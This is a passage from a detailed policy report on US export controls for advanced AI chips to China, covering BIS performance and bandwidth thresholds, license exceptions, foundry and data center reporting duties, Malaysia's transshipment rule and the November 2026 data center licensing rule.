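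An HBM3 stack with a package of about 110 square millimeters scores 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A GDDR7 chip, a fast type of graphics memory, delivers 128 gigabytes per second from a package of about 168 square millimeters, which gives 0.8. The limit therefore separates HBM from other memory by a wide margin, and an HBM maker could not easily redesign its product to fall below the limit. Memory above the limit needs a license for Macau and Country Group D:5, unless a narrow license exception applies. The memory limit does not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor, as in an H20. BIS treats such a package as a processor, and the processor limits at that time did not depend on memory.

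This is why the H20 needed no license until April 2025. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to send the H20, or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China and the other D:5 countries or to companies headquartered there. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing a few days later. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, without having to publish a rule, so the limits did not appear in 3A090. They became public when the Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers a chip would need a license if its total DRAM bandwidth reached 1,400 gigabytes per second, its input and output bandwidth reached 1,100, or the two together reached 1,700. The H20's DRAM bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second was far above the DRAM limit.

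Exporting chips above the April threshold required a license, and at first officials granted none. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July, it said officials had assured it that they would grant licenses.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS put this relaxation into a rule in January 2026, covering chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,920 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS appears to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits,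 with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of roughly 8,000.

Under the January rule, a chip needs a license for China whether or not it reaches these thresholds, but the thresholds affect how BIS reviews the application. If the chip is below both and the applicant makes the necessary certifications, BIS decides case by case. If the chip reaches either, BIS applies a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere.

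Foundries make most of these processors in Taiwan, but a laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment, so the chips must enter the country and leave it again. The Computer & Internet Lawyer notes that they would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry. Unlike a direct shipment from Taiwan, this route would also create an American import record and export declaration, which are useful for counting chips.

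None of these bandwidth limits triggers a periodic report by itself. The government learns a chip's bandwidth when an exporter applies for a license or seeks an exception that depends on it. Under the January rule, an applicant must give BIS the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, amount of memory in the package and peak power consumption. This information does not include the total memory bandwidth in a country such as Malaysia, so an analyst would have to work that out from the models and quantities in other records.

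### Building just below the line

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in November 2023 that Nvidia was preparing two smaller data center cards for China alongside the H20. The L20 had a density of 3.14, below a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, below a limit of 1,600.

Nvidia did the same with gaming cards. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so Nvidia reduced it to about 4,750 for the Chinese version, the 5090 D. The 5090 D kept the original's memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia released a second version with a bandwidth of 1,344. Reuters reported in August 2025 that another Nvidia chip for China, the RTX 6000D, would have a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, 2 below the reported limit.

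The limits had some effect, since the H20 can do only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic, and that matters to a company that wants to train a large model. But a limit reduces only what it measures, and a chip designer can compensate with other features. Nvidia kept the A800's arithmetic at full speed when BIS was also measuring interconnect speed, and gave the H20 fast memory when BIS was measuring arithmetic. By the time BIS put a limit on memory, Nvidia had been selling the H20 for over a year.

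Chips below the performance thresholds are hard to count because they are mostly absent from license records. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the fiscal quarter that ended in April 2025, all from before the new license requirement. At an assumed price of $12,000 per chip, that would be about 380,000 chips. The best public evidence for these chips is Nvidia's own accounts.

The January 2026 rule is harder to design around. Its summary limits the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, though the amended regulation does not repeat this condition. BIS also caps a product's exports to China in proportion to its US sales, so a chip that Nvidia sells only in China would have an allowance of zero. Applicants must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. This requirement is sensible because a manufacturer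 can reduce a chip's performance in software and later reverse the change. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

The laboratory test should catch a chip that is faster than the application claims, although BIS allows the laboratory to test a sample of each batch. The definition of DRAM bandwidth may still leave a gap. It includes HBM and graphics memory but excludes memory that the chip reaches over its interconnect, if the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must declare interconnect bandwidth, but the January test sets no maximum for it. In principle, a designer could stay below 6,500 by connecting some of the memory through a fast interconnect. This would be slower and more awkward than placing HBM beside the processor, and BIS could still reject the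 application.

### Shorter numbers and better software

Multiplying by the bit length counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That was a reasonable weighting when developers needed 16 bits for nearly everything, but they have since learned to run many models at 8 or 4 bits with little loss of quality. One chip with a TPP of 4,700 can do about 294 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while another with the same TPP, optimized for short numbers, can do 1,175 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The second chip is four times as useful to a developer who needs only 4 bits, yet both fall below the 4,800 threshold.

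Some newer chips gain more than the usual doubling in speed when the bit length is halved. Each processor in Nvidia's GB300 system does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and about 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, and BIS uses the higher figure. Adding up TPP therefore overstates the training capacity of a developer who trains at 8 bits and gets no benefit from the extra 20,000.

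Two techniques let a chip generate more tokens per second from the same memory bandwidth without changing its score. The first is to store the model's parameters as shorter numbers. At 4 bits, the 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes instead of 30, so an H20 can read it in half the time and produce up to 267 tokens per second for a single user. The second, speculative decoding, has a small model guess the next several tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens.

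As software improves, a fixed performance limit becomes less effective at keeping developers below a given level of capability. It can still keep Chinese developers behind American ones if Americans get better chips in the meantime. The 4,800 threshold has not changed since October 2022, but in January 2026 BIS opened a path for exporting more powerful chips.

### Linking many weaker chips

A buyer can also compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s. At 400 watts for each H20 and 700 for each H100, the chips alone would draw 27 megawatts instead of 7. The owner would also need more servers, cables and spare parts, and would lose more time to communication because more chips would have to exchange partial results.

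With enough electricity, however, a large cluster of weaker chips can outperform a smaller cluster of stronger ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips, each much weaker than an Nvidia Blackwell chip. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis calculated that the system had about 1.7 times the peak processing performance of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack and used about four times as much power. A performance limit on individual chips makes a large cluster more expensive, but a determined government may pay the extra cost.

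BIS has partly responded by adding up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for instance, sets a limit of 12 million TPP for a whole data center or group of linked data centers. By the same method, a shipment of 10,000 H100s totals 158 million TPP, and a shipment of 10,000 H20s totals 24 million.

License files may already contain the necessary figures. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, includes an instruction for applicants to state the total TPP of each item, which is the sum of the TPP of its integrated circuits. The same paragraph refers to TPP allocations for individual countries, a feature of the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS may have deleted the instruction when it rescinded that rule in November.

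Total processing performance (TPP) is a poor unit for adding up a country's AI chips. A national total in TPP would count each H20 as about a seventh of an H100, even though the H20 generates text faster for a single user. To estimate how many people a country's chips could serve, an analyst would have to add up memory bandwidth separately.

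## Notices and certifications before a shipment

A seller whose chip reaches one of these limits must submit information to BIS before shipping it to China. For a mid-range card, the seller may have to file a form and wait 25 days. For an H200, the seller must provide evidence about American supply, list the buyer's customers and have the chip tested in a laboratory. In both cases, BIS can refuse the shipment while the seller still has the chips.

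### License Exception NAC

BIS created Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) in October 2023 for chips with performance "just below the restricted threshold" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). BIS chose this over requiring a license for all of these chips or leaving them alone. In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, Albanese (2023) told the White House budget office that BIS and its partner agencies wanted to evaluate the chips' security risk without burdening exporters unnecessarily.

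NAC covers the data center chips in 3A090.b, such as Nvidia's L40, which has a TPP of about 2,900 and a performance density of about 4.8. It also covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not for data centers, such as the RTX 4090 gaming card, at about 5,300. Computers containing these chips can also qualify. The H100 does not qualify because it is a data center chip above the main limit. Nvidia avoided having to give notice for the 4090 by selling Chinese gamers a slower version, the 4090 D.

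At first, sellers had to notify BIS only about shipments to China and Macau. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) explains that BIS split the exception in two in April 2024. NAC now covers exports and reexports to Macau, to Country Group D:5 and to companies headquartered in those places, wherever the chips are going. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers the same kinds of chips bound for certain other countries, such as Saudi Arabia, and requires no notice. Sanctions rule out Russia, Iran and several other D:5 countries, so most notices presumably concern China. A seller also can't use NAC if the shipment needs a license because of the buyer or the intended use, such as when the buyer is on the Entity List.

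BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* describes the notification procedure. The seller first gets a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. It then fills in BIS's online license application, marks it "NAC" and enters the buyer, any intermediaries, the end user, the intended use, the quantity and the price. The seller must also provide the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density and a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. BIS needs this document because a chip with a TPP of 5,300 is eligible if it is for gaming but not if it is for data centers.

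BIS has 25 calendar days from the date it registers the notice, and during that time it can tell the seller to apply for a license. If it hasn't, its tracking website shows either a confirmation number on the 25th day or a message that the seller can't use NAC and must apply for a license. The seller can't treat the lack of a reply as permission. Albanese called this a "prior notification and approval process", which describes it more accurately than the exception's name does. The 25-day count pauses during a government shutdown, a catastrophe or a computer failure lasting several days. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so a seller who had filed the day before it began would have waited more than two months.

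If the chips leave from the United States, the seller enters the confirmation number in the export declaration, so an official can match each notice with the shipments that followed it. BIS announced a separate declaration code for these shipments, C67, in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024).

Matching notices to export declarations is important because the quantity in a notice is only a ceiling. One notice can cover many shipments of the same item to the same end user, and the seller may guess the total from expected sales. Suppose a seller notifies BIS of 5,000 L40s for a medical imaging company in Shenzhen but ships only 3,000. NAC doesn't require the seller to report the lower number, so officials would need export declarations to find it, and those may not exist if the cards left from Taiwan.

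A NAC file is still more informative than a declaration in some ways. It gives the end use and the chip's performance, which an analyst would otherwise have to work out from a model name. It also shows demand for exports that BIS refused, which shipping records can't. But the form doesn't require serial numbers or, if the end user is a cloud company, a list of the customers who will rent the chips.

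NAC probably still works this way after the November 2026 rule. The AI Diffusion Rule revised both NAC and ACA, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). NAC is more than a year older than that rule, so rescinding the rule in November should have removed the revisions and left the exception in place. Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS restored the earlier license requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, which NAC and ACA were written to relax. The 2024 version of ACA does not cover Malaysia or the other four countries that BIS added in November.

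### License Exception HBM

Sellers can't use NAC or ACA for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) attributes this to BIS's concern that buyers could divert the memory into other products. A graphics card is already a finished product, but separately sold HBM can be used with any processor designed to take it, including a Chinese one.

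BIS made a narrower exception for some of this memory in December 2024. License Exception HBM is meant for chip designers outside the restricted countries who have their chips packaged in China. The designer must buy the memory and have it shipped directly to the packaging plant. The memory must also have a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Since the controls begin above 2, the exception covers only a narrow range of older products. An HBM2 stack that carries 256 gigabytes per second in a 92-square-millimeter package has a density of 2.8 and qualifies. A faster version, at 307 gigabytes per second, has a density just over 3.3 and doesn't qualify, nor does the next generation, HBM2E, at about 4.2.

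The seller doesn't have to notify BIS of each shipment, but it must investigate warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags", and report any it can't resolve. For instance, a plant that receives 10,000 stacks and sends back packages containing only 8,000 should have an explanation for the other 2,000. This arrangement requires little work from BIS and directs officials' attention to suspicious cases, but it depends on the seller noticing a problem and reporting its own customer. If nothing goes wrong, BIS receives no reports, so these filings can't be used to estimate how much memory went to China. Most HBM comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and shipments from South Korea don't produce a US export declaration.

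### Applying to sell an H200 to China

The January 2026 policy for the H200 and similar chips requires much more. An exporter must file a set of certifications to get case-by-case review. Some state facts that BIS could check before deciding, while others are promises about what a Chinese data center will do later.

| What the applicant files | Who has the information | What BIS gets |
|---|---|---|
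| Number of units shipped to US customers | exporter | a past fact |
| Evidence that US orders and foundry capacity won't suffer | exporter and foundry | mostly a forecast |
| Customer-screening procedures | buyer | a description |
| Remote users tied to eight listed places | buyer | a list of intended users |
| Physical security at the site | buyer | a description |
| No military or other prohibited use | buyer | a promise |
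| Performance test of every shipment | US laboratory | a measurement |

The remote-user list is the most useful item for learning who rents chips. It must include every intended customer that is located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is headquartered there. BIS set no minimum size, so a Chinese cloud company would have to list nearly all its customers, including a start-up that plans to rent one chip for an afternoon. The November 2026 rule on data centers, by contrast, applies only above 12 million TPP.

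The list is likely to be out of date soon after the data center opens, because cloud customers change. The January rule doesn't set a schedule for updating it, although BIS could make updates a condition of an individual license. The exporter also has to get the names from the buyer, or from someone else in the deal who knows them. In a sale to Alibaba, for example, Nvidia would in effect be passing on Alibaba's own account of its customers.

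For cloud companies, the exporter must also verify that neither the company nor its customers will give barred parties, such as military users, remote access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. The company and its customers also may not transfer the weights, or parameters, of a model trained on the chips to anyone not already named on the license unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this seems to bar customers from publishing such a model's weights online, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do with their models. It is hard to see how an exporter in California could verify any of this in advance.

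The laboratory test is easier to trust because the laboratory must have its headquarters and do the testing in the United States, and it can't have a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee. It checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, much as a company does with its auditor. But BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and every exporter using it then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

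An exporter can apply first and commit to submitting the certificate later, so BIS may approve a sale before anyone has tested the chips. But the exporter can't ship until the laboratory has confirmed the specifications and BIS has the certificate. BIS doesn't ask the laboratory to record serial numbers, which seems like a missed opportunity because they would help later inspectors identify the chips.

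BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. An applicant could barely read a large cloud company's customer list in that time, and collecting evidence about global foundry capacity would take longer.

### Malaysia's notice rule

US export declarations don't cover chips leaving Malaysia. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced its own export control on high-performance AI chips of US origin, effective immediately. The control also covers transshipment and transit, in which chips pass through Malaysia on the way to another country.

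The ministry relied on the "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods not on the country's list of strategic items. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods leave. The ministry announced that AI chips would need a permit, and described this as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

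Malaysia's waiting period is five days longer than NAC's, but the more important difference is which government receives the filing. Under NAC, sellers notify the US government about chips going to China or to a Chinese-owned company. Malaysia requires sellers to notify its own government about chips leaving the country, including those that arrived lawfully and may have been running there for a year. An analyst who knew how many chips had entered Malaysia could subtract these departures to estimate how many remain.

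The announcement did not give a performance threshold for "high-performance" chips. "US origin" presumably includes chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, since the rule would otherwise miss most high-performance chips. Renting chips to Chinese customers isn't an export, so it requires no filing. The rule works best on companies that mean to comply, though it also lets Malaysian prosecutors use their own law to charge someone who ships chips without a permit.

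### Two American bills

The GAIN AI Act, whose main sponsor was Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have required companies applying for a license to export advanced chips to China or another country of concern to certify that US customers had been given the first chance to buy them. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

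The Senate text would have covered some chips that fall below the main BIS limit. Besides its tests of processing power, the bill counted a chip as advanced if its total DRAM bandwidth reached 1,400 gigabytes per second, the same figure that Intel had given its Chinese customers that April. The H20 would have met this test. For chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the bill went beyond certification and declared a policy of denying licenses.

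Nvidia answered that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the GAIN bill would solve a problem that didn't exist. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, supported the bill. A month after Congress dropped it, BIS put a similar condition into the January rule, requiring H200 exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders. BIS could drop this requirement without asking Congress.

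The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to notify the responsible congressional committees before it licenses advanced chips for export to China or another adversary. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the license, a process borrowed from the law on arms sales. Representative Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and the committee approved it by a wide margin in January 2026.

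Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Even if OVERWATCH became law, Congress could rarely stop a sale, because the president could veto a joint resolution blocking it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution. The bill's more practical effect would be to show lawmakers individual deals before they happened, whereas committees now have to know enough to ask about them.

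### What officials can do with advance notice

The main advantage of advance notice is that BIS can act before the chips leave. It can ask who owns the buyer, compare the address with intelligence reports, and require a license or refuse one. If it grants a license, it can attach conditions, such as later inspections, that the seller would have little reason to accept after being paid.

A report filed after shipment can be more accurate than a notice, because the seller knows what it shipped. A notice gives only the intended use, and the buyer may use the chips for something else. To count chips, officials would ideally have both a notice and a report with the same reference number. NAC comes close to this for shipments from the United States, where the export declaration serves as the report.

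Buyers can also split their orders. Suppose a company wants 8,000 L40s for a purpose that BIS would probably question. It sets up four subsidiaries, and each orders 2,000 from a different distributor. BIS receives four notices from four sellers, each for a modest purchase by an unremarkable company. An official who looked for a shared director or address could connect them, but the NAC procedure has no step for adding up purchases by related buyers.

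Resale is an even easier way around the notice. ACA allows transfers within China without notice, so the imaging company in Shenzhen could sell its 3,000 cards to an AI developer across town the following week. The parties would need a written purchase order, and the buyer couldn't be one that needs a license, such as a company on the Entity List. BIS's records would still list the imaging company as the end user. Allowing these transfers without notice makes some sense, since BIS has little ability to supervise sales between two Chinese companies. But it means a NAC file is good evidence of a chip's first owner in China and weak evidence of any later one.

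All of this takes staff time. Twenty-five days is enough to check a company registry and a few databases, but rarely enough to arrange a visit to a foreign site. If BIS falls behind, it can tell sellers to apply for licenses instead, but that adds to the applications it has to review. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications were in limbo because of turmoil at BIS, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. If BIS can't keep up with applications, it is unlikely to make much use of a list of 10,000 remote users.

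### Delay and confidentiality

Exporters complain mainly that this process is slow and makes them disclose commercial secrets. On the delay, BIS responds that a notice is quicker than a license application, which can take 90 days under its regulations, or longer if the count of days is paused. A seller can also file one notice for a year's expected sales and wait only once. Data center operators usually order months ahead, so a 25-day wait needn't delay a project.

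Uncertainty about approval is probably a bigger problem for sellers than the wait. A Chinese customer planning a data center has to choose its chips before it knows whether BIS will allow them, and Huawei can promise delivery without US approval. Faster processing would help only a little. BIS could do more by publishing examples of the buyers and uses it normally accepts, although dishonest buyers could use those examples to make themselves look acceptable.

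Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, congressional committees can request these filings but can't release them unless the full committee decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. OVERWATCH would increase the risk of leaks by letting more people see pending deals, but members of Congress already handle similar information about arms sales.

These protections help the buyer less, because a Chinese cloud company may worry less about its competitors than about the US government, which receives its customer list. BIS uses such lists to decide whom to investigate and restrict, so it can hardly promise not to. Some buyers will accept this to get an H200, and others will buy Chinese chips or look for a smuggler.

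Outside researchers complain that they can see almost none of these filings. BIS could publish annual totals of the chips in NAC notices and approved licenses without naming anyone. Even that might reveal trade secrets, because Nvidia sells so many of these chips that a national total could come close to its sales figure.

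## Recurring reports on quantities, data centers and remote users

Notices and license applications start to go out of date once the chips arrive. BIS needs further reports after the sale to keep its information current, and it has tried requiring them from foundries, data centers and exporters.

The table shows the status of these systems in early December 2026. The data center license is now BIS's main way of finding out who rents large numbers of chips, although it isn't a recurring report.

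| System | Who files | Trigger | Contents | Interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry report | foundry | making top-tier chips for an "authorized" designer | designer, product, quantity sold, vetting form | quarterly | in force since January 2025 |
| Validated end user report | approved data center | having the approval | chip inventory | twice a year | in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule totals | exporters and large operators | shipments counted against ceilings | running totals of TPP | none | never enforced, now rescinded |
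| Data center license | exporter or data center | more than 12 million TPP for companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country | a license application | none | in force since November 19, 2026 |
| Five-country report | exporter, reexporter or transferor | license-free delivery to a US-headquartered company | not in BIS's summary | not in BIS's summary | in force since November 19, 2026 |

### Foundry reports

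In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die from TSMC, which US rules barred from making such chips for Huawei. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo because a die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the Huawei product. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, later reported that officials estimated TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies.

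BIS aimed to stop this kind of order with its January 2025 rule on foundries. It wrote that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical". BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090. A designer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

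A foundry can overcome the rule's presumption that it is making restricted data center chips if its customer is trustworthy. BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Apple. It also created a category of "authorized" designers, which it has not vetted in the same way. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up mostly of US allies and partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

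Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS a report with the authorized designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, the model numbers if the foundry knows them, and the quantity of each 3A090.a chip sold that quarter. The foundry attaches a vetting form about the designer. The questions on the form include whether the designer is on a government screening list, whether it has listed a freight company as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If any answer is "yes", the foundry has to investigate before going ahead.

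Each report is due about a month after the quarter ends, so a chip sold on August 1 should appear in a report due on November 30. A four-month delay is too long to stop a shipment, but short enough to notice that an obscure company has started buying hundreds of thousands of large dies. BIS requires foundries to file the reports because only a few companies can make these chips, while far more companies design and package them. Packagers don't file the quarterly report, but the 24 that BIS has approved help mainly by attesting to the number of transistors in a finished package.

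However, the reports are nearly useless for counting the world's AI chips because they leave out approved designers. If TSMC makes a million processors for Nvidia and 5,000 for a start-up in Taipei, the quarterly report covers only the 5,000. BIS chose this approach to learn about designers it didn't know, and it can add reporting duties for approved companies later if it becomes worried about them.

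The authorized category is also temporary, so the reports cover only a designer's first months under scrutiny. Under the January 2025 text, a designer can be authorized after April 13, 2026 only if it has applied to become approved, and it loses the status 180 days after applying. A designer that applied on April 13 would have lost it on October 10. If BIS approves the designer, the foundry no longer has to report on the designer's chips. Otherwise, the foundry must overcome the presumption another way or get a license.

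Even for an authorized designer, the quantity sold isn't the number of finished accelerators. Foundries commonly sell whole wafers, each with room for about 60 dies of the H100's size, and some of those dies won't work. BIS learns from the report who bought the silicon from the foundry, but the foundry doesn't have to track the chips to a data center. An official would therefore know that the Taipei start-up had received 5,000 processors, but not whether they ended up in Taiwan, Brazil or Thailand.

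### Inventories from approved data centers

A Data Center Validated End User reports from the place where the chips are running. BIS began this program in October 2024 to let data centers it had examined in advance receive chips without a separate license for each order. An interagency committee reviews the applicants, who must disclose their identity and ownership, explain how they keep records, and certify that they will follow the program's rules.

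An approved operator's twice-yearly inventory reports cover chips that leave or fail as well as those that arrive. Suppose an operator has 20,000 chips in January. By July it has received another 5,000, moved 1,000 to a site in another city and scrapped 300 that had failed. It would report 23,700 chips in July, while an analyst adding up shipments would count 25,000. These reports are the only filings in the table that directly measure how many chips are installed.

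Its coverage is poor because operators have to volunteer. A Malaysian data center that could buy Nvidia chips without a license had little reason to invite US officials to examine its records. The November rule may change this, since many Malaysian operators now need licenses and would benefit from a standing approval, but the operators most worth watching are still the least likely to apply.

BIS also has to trust the operator between inspections. If 2,000 chips left a data center on January 2, BIS might not learn of it until the next report, and a dishonest operator could keep reporting them as present.

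### The AI Diffusion Rule's running totals

BIS came closest to a worldwide accounting system with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have let most countries each receive up to 790 million TPP in total under ordinary licenses from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. To enforce this ceiling, BIS would have had to keep a running total of licensed shipments to each country.

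Large cloud companies could have earned a broader approval if they placed no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of these countries. BIS would have needed each company's worldwide total to check that percentage. The rule would therefore have given officials useful data series on licensed imports by country and computing power by large operator.

Neither total would have been complete. A buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. Thirty such buyers in one country could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's three-year ceiling, while the official total stayed at zero. The rule also largely exempted buyers in 18 allied countries and places, and the totals would have started in 2025, leaving out chips already installed.

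Most of the compliance duties were due to begin on May 15, 2025, the same month that BIS decided not to enforce the rule, so the totals never existed. The formal rescission in November 2026 also removed the classification BIS had created for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS replaced the rule with one that depends less on how much computing power a country has and more on which companies use it.

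### What the November 2026 rule requires of data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. The rule restricts the supply and use of the chips inside the data center. It does not treat remote access to chips as an export, although some news coverage describes it that way. BIS has narrowed its 2009 position on cloud computing but has not dropped it.

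A seller needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to ask. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval.

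The requirement covers the chips in 3A090 except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. It also applies when a company, such as a Taiwanese server maker, builds a controlled US chip into a foreign product, however small the chip's share of the product's value. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

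The license requirement applies whether or not the data center had Chinese customers when it bought the chips. Suppose an operator in Johor bought 1,000 H100s years ago and now rents 700 of them, or 11.1 million TPP, to a Chinese software company. If the operator agrees to rent the company another 60, the total will pass 12 million and the operator will need a license, even though no chips move. The same is true if the operator bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the original exporter.

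### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

For H100s, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, at 11,984,824 TPP. Renting one more would put it above the threshold, at 12,000,656 TPP.

Each processor in Nvidia's newer GB300 system has a TPP of 60,000, based on its speed with 4-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

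The operator could rent out up to 200 of these chips without a license, which is required only above a total TPP of 12 million. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 with a combined TPP of 4.32 million, so the operator could rent out two full racks without a license, but not three.

These two sets of chips have nearly the same TPP but are not equally useful. A developer training with 8-bit numbers would get about a third less peak performance from 200 GB300 processors than from 757 H100s. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process any faster than 8-bit ones, the GB300s would be twice as fast as the H100s.

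The threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 757 H100s, is a substantial amount of computing power. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training run would take about five months on 757 H100s. Leading American developers have used clusters more than 100 times as large, so a Chinese company staying under the threshold at one data center would struggle to keep up with them. It could still train a good model without BIS receiving a filing about it.

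TPP is also a rate, so the threshold doesn't distinguish a short rental from a long one. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for an hour is far above 12 million TPP but uses only 10,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below the threshold and uses more than 6 million. If BIS wants to know how much training a customer could have done, it will also need to ask for the rental dates.

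### Linked data centers and split orders

BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the requirement just by splitting a customer's computing among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company runs 400 H100s for a Chinese customer in Johor and 400 in Singapore, and treats the two sites as a single pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the company needs a license.

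The same customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators. It would have 2,800 chips and about 44 million TPP, but no operator would be above 12 million. Splitting the order would make it harder to train one model, because training across distant sites with slow connections is difficult. It would be much less of a problem for serving a finished model to the public, since each site can answer different users. The threshold should therefore work better against large training runs than against other uses.

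It isn't entirely clear from BIS's explanation whether a data center's total combines all its Chinese customers or is counted separately for each one. BIS refers in some places to computing power for "companies" based in the restricted countries and in others to access for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, each has 1.6 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest, which suggests that the firm expects BIS to add them together. The firm also identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

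Intermediaries are another difficulty. The rule covers "indirect" access, so the license requirement still applies if a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 H100s from the Johor operator and sublets them to a company in Hangzhou. BIS expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. But the operator may see only the reseller's name on the contract, and the reseller has a strong commercial reason not to disclose its customers, who might then deal with the operator directly.

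Some computing power is outside the rule. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data center in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States appear unaffected. Chips below the limits in 3A090, such as the H20, also seem exempt. A Malaysian data center could presumably rent 10,000 H20s to a Chinese developer without applying, even though their combined TPP is nearly twice the threshold.

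### The exclusion for recommender systems

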